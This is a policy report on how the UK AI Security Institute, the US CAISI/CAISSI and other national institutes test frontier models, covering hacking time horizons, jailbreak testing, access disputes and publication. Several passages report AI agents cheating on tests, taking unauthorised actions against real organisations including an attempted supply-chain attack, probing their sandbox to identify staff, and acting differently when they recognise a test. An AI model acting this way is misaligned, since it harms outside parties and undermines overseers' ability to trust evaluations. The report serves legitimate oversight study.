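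## The UK AI Security Institute: direct testing of models

Britain's AI Security Institute is in almost the opposite position to the EU AI Office. It can't order developers to do anything, but it has tested dozens of advanced models itself and published many of the results.

### From safety to security

In the institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave two reasons for the state to test models: developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and only governments could run national security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge. For instance, judging whether a chatbot's advice about a pathogen would work may require information that no company should hold.

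The government announced on 14 February 2025 that it was changing "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name. In a statement recorded in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, linked the institute's work to national security and protection from crime. The institute also became a partner of the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, criticised this turn towards defence in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*. It argued that frontier models themselves introduce security threats into the armed forces, because attackers can exploit the models' weaknesses.

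The new name suggests a bigger change than the institute's work shows. In a letter to Parliament, Kyle wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, so loss of control stayed on the agenda. Some social harms did lose their place. At the launch in 2023 the government had promised to explore everything from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. In 2025 it said that the institute would not focus on freedom of speech, and bias is not among the subjects of the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which came out that December. That report covers the following areas:

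- *Hacking*: finding and exploiting flaws in software, and developing malware.
- *Chemistry and biology*: answering expert questions, writing laboratory instructions and solving problems in experiments.
- *Autonomy and loss of control*: completing long software tasks, doing simplified AI research, copying itself to other computers, and deliberately doing badly in tests.
- *Safeguards*: how hard it is to make a model answer requests that its developer has trained it to refuse.
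- *Societal impacts*: political persuasion, emotional dependence on chatbots, and AI agents that handle money.

The first three areas resemble three of the four risks named in the EU's Code of Practice, although the institute has no published results on nuclear or radiological weapons. Its research on political persuasion overlaps with the fourth, harmful manipulation. The institute leaves out "diffuse economic or environmental effects", which are closer to what the observatories study. It also concentrates on language models and pays much less attention to image generators.

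That last gap came up in the House of Commons in May 2026. According to Westminster Brief, a site that reproduces parliamentary debates, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds objected that the institute's testing had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over three million sexualised images. The minister had just told another MP that other regulations apply to AI when people use it, and that a 2026 law lets the government bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content. Dodds's example is a good reason not to treat the institute as a general safety check, because a model can pass every test for hacking and biology and still cause this kind of harm. The institute could not have blocked the model's release anyway.

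### The first trends report

The institute published the trends report on 18 December 2025. It drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models, the newest released that October. *AI Security Institute* (2025), a UK government factsheet about the report, describes it as the institute's first public overview. Until then, the institute had shared its results mainly with government and the developers, though it had published a few, such as those from its joint tests with the American institute in late 2024.

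| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks at the level of an apprentice | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Simplified steps towards self-replication | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below PhD-level experts, 2022 | 60% above them, 2025 |
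| Expert time needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

In 2025 the AI Security Institute also tested the first model that could complete any of its expert-level hacking tasks, which normally require more than ten years' experience. Models still struggled with attacks with many stages. In a simulated network with nine targets, they reached the easiest of the first three increasingly often but rarely reached the other two.

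The institute had made the biology questions difficult, and the experts answered only 38% of them correctly. The best model's score was 60% higher, which means it got about 61% right. The institute also tested whether models help people without scientific training write workable instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of success for those who used a frontier model were 4.7 times the odds for those who had only the internet. If 20 in 100 people had succeeded with the internet alone, about 54 in 100 would have succeeded with a model. The institute checked some of the models' instructions in a laboratory. But models could not yet design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish.

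The institute's staff test safeguards by posing as attackers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of them trying to get a chatbot to list the ingredients for anthrax, and turning to a custom algorithm when it refused. The institute has found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that works across many forbidden requests, for every system it has tested. Finding one can take seven hours of expert work, which is a real obstacle for an amateur, but safeguards have improved unevenly. Some recent models could be bypassed with simple tricks that anyone could look up, and more capable models were hardly better protected than weaker ones. A regulator therefore can't assume that a company has strengthened a model's safeguards as its abilities have grown.

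The self-replication results require more caution. They cover simplified versions of 11 of 20 tasks, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing power. Models did best at the early steps, and the institute considered them unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found none, though in a few cases a model identified the situation as a test and behaved differently.

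Ministers said in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the report would become a regular publication. By late October 2026 the institute had listed no second edition. It had instead published several dozen separate posts and papers, which reach readers sooner but leave them to work out the overall picture themselves.

### How the cyber time horizon works

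The institute's best-known figure is its estimate of how fast AI is getting better at hacking. It rests on the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The institute took the method from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, explains how it applies the method to hacking:

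1. *Collecting tasks.* The institute's "narrow cyber suite" consists of self-contained exercises in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness, for example in a website or in a program whose code it first has to reconstruct.
2. *Measuring human time.* Each task gets an estimate of how long an expert would need. For over a third of the tasks the institute timed real experts. For the others it relies on experts' guesses.
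3. *Running the models.* A model works on each task alone, with simple tools, and may use at most 2.5 million tokens.
4. *Finding the horizon.* Success usually becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The institute estimates the length at which a model would still succeed 80% of the time.
5. *Finding the trend.* It fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date, which gives a doubling time.

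For the fourth step, METR's method uses a curve of this kind:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person would need, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k describes how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. An 80% chance of success requires (t / h)ᵏ = 0.25. If k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model that can do 64-minute tasks half the time can do 16-minute tasks 80% of the time.

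The institute estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025. The estimate applies only to tasks like those in the suite, and only with the 2.5-million-token limit. The model's own working time can differ from its horizon. It may finish a task in two minutes, or spend an hour on something a person would see at once.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% success rates. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and it published this figure in May. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to 45 minutes at the first rate (2.8 times) and 94 minutes at the second (5.9 times).

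Part of the change probably comes from the choice of starting date. The 8-month figure appears in the trends report beside data going back to early 2023, whereas the newer estimate starts in late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. If progress sped up then, an estimate that includes the slower years will be longer even if the pace did not change between November and February. The newer estimate is fairly robust in other respects. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and METR's data on software tasks since late 2024 imply 4.2 months.

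The estimate was already out of date when the institute published it, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done much better than either trend predicted. The institute could not tell whether these models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. On 7 September the AI minister told Parliament that the horizon had doubled every five months and that the most recent models had substantially exceeded this trend (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). MPs who relied on that statement were using a rate that the institute had calculated seven months earlier.

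### Where the measure runs out

To find the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, the institute needs tasks long enough that the model fails some. Its suite has only six tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. With the token limit in place, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and it always solved the sixth when the institute removed the limit. Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

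With results like these, a true horizon of 15 hours would look much the same as one of 150. The AI Security Institute shows this with very wide upper error bars for both models, but a policymaker who looks only at the central estimates could easily miss the uncertainty. If the institute kept using the same tasks, its chart would eventually flatten while models went on improving. The human completion times are also least certain for the few long tasks, because very few experts have attempted them.

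The limit of 2.5 million tokens keeps the measure usable for a little longer, because without it success rates are too high for the institute to calculate horizons. A fixed limit also makes comparisons over time fair. If each new model were given more tokens than the last, testers couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the extra tokens.

But results under the limit understate what models can do. In its larger simulations the institute allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many, and it believes that models would do better still with more. Newer models benefit most from a higher limit, so the limit can also hide part of the progress from one model to the next. Suppose an old model solves 40% of a set of tasks under the limit and 45% without it, while a new one solves 60% and 85%. The gain is 20 points under the limit and 40 without it. In the summer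 of 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reported that raising the limits changed both the measured ability of AI agents and how fast the frontier appeared to move.

Test results also depend on the testers' skill. For the trends report, the AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving a model's scaffold, the instructions and tools around it, and the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The best scaffold also needed only about 13% of the tokens a basic one used to reach the same success rate. The time horizon is based on a simple scaffold, which a criminal group could presumably improve on in a few months. The institute also often can't retrain the models it tests, because developers don't always allow it.

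The time horizon is still a useful measure despite these limitations. It gave governments a number for the pace of change when most had only anecdotes. Most of its known errors lead it to underestimate what models can do, so an official could reasonably treat it as a minimum. But nobody knows how far models exceed that minimum, and the gap probably grows with each new model.

### Targets without defenders

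Other features of the tests can make models look more dangerous than they are. The institute's tasks don't include the security staff who would notice odd traffic and lock accounts at a real company, and they cover only some of the skills a real attack requires.

The institute's "cyber ranges", networks of computers that imitate a company's, are more realistic. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network. In the trends report, models rarely got past the opening stages of a range, but GPT-5.5 has since completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges. These networks are small and undefended, though, and the model starts with access already gained. A model that completes them has shown real skill but may still be unable to break into a larger, defended network.

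The institute accepts this objection. It wrote in May 2026 that its evidence did not show how these capabilities would translate to defended systems, and that it was building harder ranges and adding active defences. The objection is also weaker for some targets. A well-staffed bank has the defenders that the ranges lack, but a small hospital or a rural water company may not, so for their regulators an undefended network could be a fairly realistic test.

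Models can also score well by cheating. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. Raw scores could therefore be too high, because a model that, for example, finds the answer in a file the testers forgot to hide has not shown that it can break into anything. The cheating is also informative, since a model that ignores the rules of a test may also ignore rules when it is used in an office.

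During a routine hacking test at the institute in the summer, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident itself. In October it published an investigation into why the model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, an attack through software that other people rely on. It also tightened the security of its test environment and said that more work remained. The institute had a milder warning in April, when an agent in a sealed-off environment on its research platform worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity, and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

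These episodes changed what the institute looks for. At first it mostly tested whether a model could do something dangerous when told to. By September it was also running simulations to see what models do without being told, and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In December it warned that models' visible reasoning was becoming less dependable for overseeing them. Unprompted behaviour may matter to a regulator as much as capability, because a company can cause damage with an agent it bought for harmless work.

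Other findings from 2026 concern how long only a few people have access to a dangerous capability. The institute narrowed its estimate of the lead that closed models have over open-weight ones in hacking. It also examined a common protection for biological models, which is to leave dangerous data out of their training. This worked well at first, but users could undo it with further training. A government that relies on this protection would need to check how the model behaves after someone has modified it.

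### Access by agreement

The institute can test a model that is already on sale as any customer could, but it needs the developer's consent to test one earlier. It has formal partnerships with companies including Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Developers give it access to model checkpoints, sometimes before release and sometimes with different safeguards from those in the public version. Testing a model with weaker safeguards can show what a criminal would get from the public version after defeating its safeguards.

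Developers' cooperation with testing has been uneven from the start. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to testing before release. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that a parliamentary committee found the next year that some developers had not given the institute the access it needed, and called on the government to name any that had refused. Access had improved by June 2026. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release.

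In September the arrangement broke down. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model. A government spokesperson, cited in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, replied that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, cites an American official who said the aim was to secure US systems first. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a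 model.

The institute could not wait and buy access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had made it available only to a set of American organisations. For a while, the institute had no way to examine one of the most capable models in the world, despite its skill, its budget and its hundred or so experts.

The Trump administration reversed its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the first press report of the request on 24 September and the report of its reversal on 11 October. The interruption was probably longer, since Anthropic had already held back a model by 24 September. On 12 October the government confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models.

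Supporters of voluntary access can point to the dozens of vulnerabilities that Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding in models before their release. A company that trusts the testers may also show them more than a law would require, such as a version without safeguards. And in this case the obstacle was a foreign government, which goodwill between the institute and Anthropic did little to overcome.

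Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should depend less on early access to unreleased models. They suggest that it help build a British industry of independent AI testers and do more research on topics such as identifying and tracing AI agents. This could make the institute useful whatever the White House decides. But ministers would not learn from either activity what an unreleased model can do, and finding that out was the main reason for having an institute.

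### Plans for legal powers

A law could oblige developers to give the institute access, and Labour came close to promising one. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* quotes the party's 2024 manifesto, which committed it to "binding regulation" of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. By early December 2026 the government had apparently introduced no bill to regulate these companies or to establish the institute in law.

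The government has moved towards legislation in more general terms. In a letter to a parliamentary committee on 23 September 2026, Narayan (2026) said only that the full range of interventions remained under consideration. The minister went further on 12 October in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026): "We will legislate wherever necessary." *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026), published the same day, announced measures that deal more with incidents than with access. The government will look at using the rules in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to have serious AI incidents and near misses reported. Officials would have learned about the summer's escapes from such reports, but they wouldn't learn that a new model had become twice as good at hacking if it had caused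 no incident or near miss.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten gaps in British law. The gaps also include the lack of any power to stop a dangerous model and of any control over models that companies use only internally. Twelve days later Prime Minister Burnham set out four principles for Britain's G20 presidency. One is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. According to the transcript that Byrne published, Burnham suggested that these experts might be "embedded within the AI labs". That would give them closer access than the institute has now, but Burnham called the principles the start of a conversation and did not announce a law.

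A British law requiring testing would also have limits. The most natural way to enforce it would be to make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would work for a model like GPT-6 Astra, whose developer wants British customers, but it would have done little about Mythos 5.1 in September, when Anthropic wasn't offering the model in Britain. To get access to such models, the institute would need an agreement with the US government as well as powers from Parliament.

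### What reaches the public

The institute chooses what to publish, which limits what regulators can learn from its tests. In its trends report, it combined scores into general trends and did not name the models or companies in its results. A bank regulator could learn from the report that the best models had reached expert level on some hacking tasks, but not whether a model that many banks had just bought was one of them. The institute said that it wanted to show the direction of progress rather than rank developers, and that it withheld details of its most sensitive tests to prevent misuse.

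The dates in the trends report can also mislead. The institute plots each result at the date of the model's first release, even if it tested a later checkpoint. If a model came out in early 2023 and the institute tested an improved version a year later, the better score appears on the chart at early 2023. This makes the starting point too high, so later progress looks slower than it was. The institute notes this in an appendix.

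In 2026 the institute became more open, publishing results for named models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and the Chinese model Kimi K3, usually about hacking or unauthorised behaviour. It has apparently not published named models' biology scores. There is a good reason for this, because a public ranking of models by their usefulness for making bioweapons would help someone trying to make one choose a model. But without those scores, outsiders cannot judge whether a particular company's precautions against biological misuse are adequate.

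Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the institute's dependence on developers' consent leads it to go easy on them. There is no public evidence that it has done so, and it has published several unflattering findings about models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but outsiders would not know if it had softened or dropped others.

The UK government uses the institute's findings more widely than the publications suggest. It says they inform its daily work with AI companies, national security partners and other countries. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses on defending themselves. The government doesn't list regulators of banks, hospitals and water companies among those it works with in this way, so they may depend on the published results or on advice that others pass on.

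Even Parliament has had to wait for a meeting with the institute. On 7 September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a meeting it had requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months. The institute gave evidence on 13 October, the same day as current and former staff of the leading AI companies, when MPs opened the inquiry announced in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026).

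## The US centre and other national institutes: different mandates, different tests

In September 2026, the White House kept new models from Britain's AI Security Institute because it wanted American agencies to test them first. The US government's main civilian testers work in a small centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The centre tests both American and Chinese models, but most of its published results are in reports on Chinese ones.

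### One centre, three names

The Biden administration founded the centre as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Late that year it and the British institute tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and published results for both models by name.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. Much of its new mandate comes from President Trump's AI Action Plan, published the following month. CAISI says the plan directs it to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. It must also assess the capabilities of American and rival systems, the adoption of foreign AI, the state of international competition, and any security flaws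 or foreign influence that come with rivals' models. CAISI's description of the mandate includes no duty to publish its assessments of American models.

The centre is also the AI industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing. In September 2025 OpenAI described two flaws the centre had found in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. The flaws could have let an attacker control that computer and impersonate the user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, before the public heard about them.

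The centre also has agreements with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, and the company Scale AI. It helps the former evaluate AI before purchase and works with the latter on new tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first of these tests, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. The best of roughly 30 models got about 67% right. Models often answered questions even after identifying a possible harmful use. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. The test appeared 20 months after the partners announced their agreement in February 2025.

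By then the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses the president's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director.

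Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, but the centre's role in it is unclear. If the centre's findings went to the task force first, they could quickly reach people able to act on them, but an intelligence chief has less reason than a standards laboratory to publish them.

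The administration declined to release key documents about its voluntary framework for testing AI to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The two sides had reached an agreement in September. In June the House science committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that could make the centre's position more secure by establishing it in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

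### Testing Chinese models

The centre published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

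Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The centre's security tests gave buyers better reasons for caution than DeepSeek's lower mathematics score did. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. A bank that wants an agent to read customers' emails could use these hijacking results directly.

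The centre has since tested several newer models. These are its main published findings on hacking and on the gap with American models:

| Chinese model | Evaluation | Result in hacking | Position relative to US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | Best US model solved over 20% more tasks | Behind on almost every benchmark |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 50.5% on CVE-Bench; Opus 4 scored 66.7% | Behind, though the best Chinese model at its release |
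| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 32% on CTF Archive; GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% | About eight months behind overall |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 21.4% on ExploitBench; Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2% | About six months behind overall, four in hacking |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 32% on ExploitBench | Well behind the newest US models in hacking |

The short conclusions can leave out changes that matter to a regulator. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. Both models scored 40% on Cybench, one of the two hacking tests. But on CVE-Bench, which uses real software vulnerabilities, the score rose in a few months from 36.7% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 50.5% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

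The centre does publish results that are awkward for American companies. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. In 2026, however, it found DeepSeek V4 Pro more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the task.

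### What the GLM-5.2 tests involved

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the most detail on how the centre works. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, so the centre downloaded it and ran it on its own servers without needing an agreement with the company.

One of the hacking tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns points for each stage, from crashing V8 to running any code the attacker likes. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the points. Its developer, Z.ai, had published no results for hacking, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, so the centre supplied information that was missing.

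The centre also checked Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's programming ability lay roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. On PortBench, which the centre built, the scores were 41.7% and 60.7%, and the centre concluded that GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on this test. PortBench is a better check on developers' claims than a public test because the centre keeps its questions private. The centre's three mathematics tests were much less informative because all five models compared scored at least 95%.

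To compare models over time, the centre uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. It estimates a difficulty for every task and an ability for every model from the record of which models solved which tasks. On the centre's scale, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten:

odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has odds of success of 1 to 1, or 50%. If its ability is 200 points above the difficulty, the odds are about 3.2 to 1, or 76%, and at 400 points above they are 10 to 1, or 91%. The method lets the centre compare models that took different tests and fill in missing results, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on CTF Archive, which it estimated from part of the test. Estimates based on few tasks are less certain. Kimi K3's position in hacking depends on ExploitBench alone, so if the model is unusually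 good at attacking browsers, it could look better at hacking in general than it is.

Whether GLM-5.2 refused a request depended on how the centre phrased it. The model refused most of the openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused any of the ten ExploitBench tasks the centre gave it. Anybody who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so the centre treats these results as a minimum for how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

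The assessment is dated 8 July, 22 days after GLM-5.2's release. But it gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so the public version must date from then or later. A bank that wanted the government's view of the model before using it would have had to wait at least a month.

The centre was faster with Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to make the weights downloadable by 27 July. The American and British institutes published their joint results on 23 July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, whereas the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the British institute's simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32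 attack steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

To work this quickly, the testers ran only a selection of hacking tests. They reported a score of 24% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% in the earlier assessment. Small differences in how testers run a model can produce gaps like this. In mathematics, for instance, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower when the centre didn't use a prompt from Z.ai. Officials shouldn't read much into a difference of two or three points between institutes, or even between two reports from the same one.

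### American scores in reports on Chinese models

The centre had to publish scores for American models as well to show how far GLM-5.2 lagged behind them. Officials could therefore find a US government measurement of Mythos Preview's hacking ability in the appendix to a report about a Chinese competitor. The centre tested versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the outer safeguards that ordinary customers face, which suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI had cooperated.

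These comparisons show only part of what the centre may know about American models. It chose tests and models useful for judging GLM-5.2. Its biology test measured how often and in how much detail models answered sensitive questions, but not whether the answers were correct. A health regulator therefore couldn't use this test to judge whether an American model would help someone make a dangerous virus.

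In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 results came out the following month. In November the Associated Press wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research. By late that month, however, NIST also listed an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August, and guidance on responding to incidents during AI training and testing. An order that mainly concerned American models would explain most of this, but the administration does not seem to have published such an order.

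### Whether to keep American results private

Once a Chinese developer has released an open-weight model, anyone can use it, including criminals. The centre can publish a report on what the model can do without losing access to it, and the report gives defenders useful information. But American companies share unreleased models voluntarily and might stop if the centre published embarrassing results. Announcing the flaws in ChatGPT Agent before OpenAI fixed them would also have put users at risk.

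American buyers also have a practical need for reports on Chinese models. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that businesses across the American economy already use these models, and that much of this use is hard to track. It also warned that the models can behave differently from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. A company that has built its customer service on a free Chinese model may have no other source of information about how easily an attacker could hijack the model.

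The most capable models are American, so the centre publishes most about models that are less capable of causing serious harm. Its comparison scores show how large the difference is for hacking. A hospital regulator who read about Kimi K3's failures but not those scores could easily underestimate what attackers might do with a better model.

Secrecy also leaves companies' claims about their own models largely unchecked in public. Government institutes do test models, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates the problem when it argues that safety claims about AI "still rely entirely" on tests that companies run themselves or commission from firms they choose. But a hospital or a state regulator that can't see the government's results is little better off than if the tests had never taken place.

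The two joint reports from late 2024 suggest a reasonable compromise. The American and British institutes named the models, published results and kept their access. Developers may be more sensitive now that their models are better at hacking, and the centre would have good reason to withhold the details of an attack. Once a developer had fixed any flaws, the centre could still publish a summary of each American model's performance. That would inform regulators about the models most likely to change the risks they face.

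China has a similar gap in what it publishes about its own companies' models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in July 2025. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk and nine as medium risk; the other two were presumably high risk. CAICT has anonymised most of its reported test results, so a foreign regulator can learn more about a named Chinese model from the US government than from the Chinese government.

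### Japan, Singapore and France

Japan's AI Safety Institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that also works on cybersecurity. On 30 October 2026 it published an evaluation of GLM-5.3's ability to write code that exploits software flaws. The model did more than twice as well as its predecessor, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If the predecessor was GLM-5.2, this gain came within two months, in what the version numbers suggest was a minor update.

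Like the American centre with GLM-5.2, the Japanese institute needed no special access. Its report came out 77 days after the model, which is slow compared with the week the Kimi K3 tests took, but it gave Japanese companies and officials a detailed account in their own language. With the Japanese report, more than one government has examined the same family of models. If two institutes find a similar jump with different tests, a regulator has less reason to suspect that one of them made a mistake.

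Singapore's institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, has put more effort into languages and testing methods. In late 2024 the country's media and technology regulator, IMDA, organised a related exercise in which people from nine Asian countries tried to get four models to produce cultural stereotypes, both in English and in their own languages. The models included Claude, Meta's Llama and SEA-LION, a model built for South-East Asia. Participants found stereotypes in answers to ordinary requests, and found more in regional languages than in English. A tester working only in English and checking whether the models would help with bombs would probably have missed these stereotypes.

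France chose to coordinate existing bodies instead of building a new laboratory. Its National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI, founded in early 2025, brings together the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a government team that studies digital platforms. This gives it experts in several fields without the cost of a large new agency. Its mandate is wide, but it depends on other organisations for staff and equipment, and it is unlikely to test models as regularly as Britain's institute does.

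### The international network and its joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China wasn't among them. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", as the American centre had done.

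The network has no power to obtain a model from a developer. Its main contribution has been to have several countries run the same tests and compare what happens. The first three exercises differed in subject and in who took part:

| Exercise | Participants | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented facts, performance in several languages |
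| Early 2025 | Nine members, led by Singapore | Two open-weight models | Safeguards in ten languages |
| Mid-2025 | Nine members, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom | Open-weight and closed models | Agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking |

The United States took part in the first exercise but wasn't among the nine participants in the second or third.

The pilot with Llama was partly a test of the three institutes' own methods, and they found that small differences in method could change the results for the same model. For example, one institute might tell the model to reply with only a letter, while another lets it reason first. One might also run a compressed version of the model that makes slightly more mistakes. If each institute then published a single score, a minister could mistake the difference between the scores for a change in the model.

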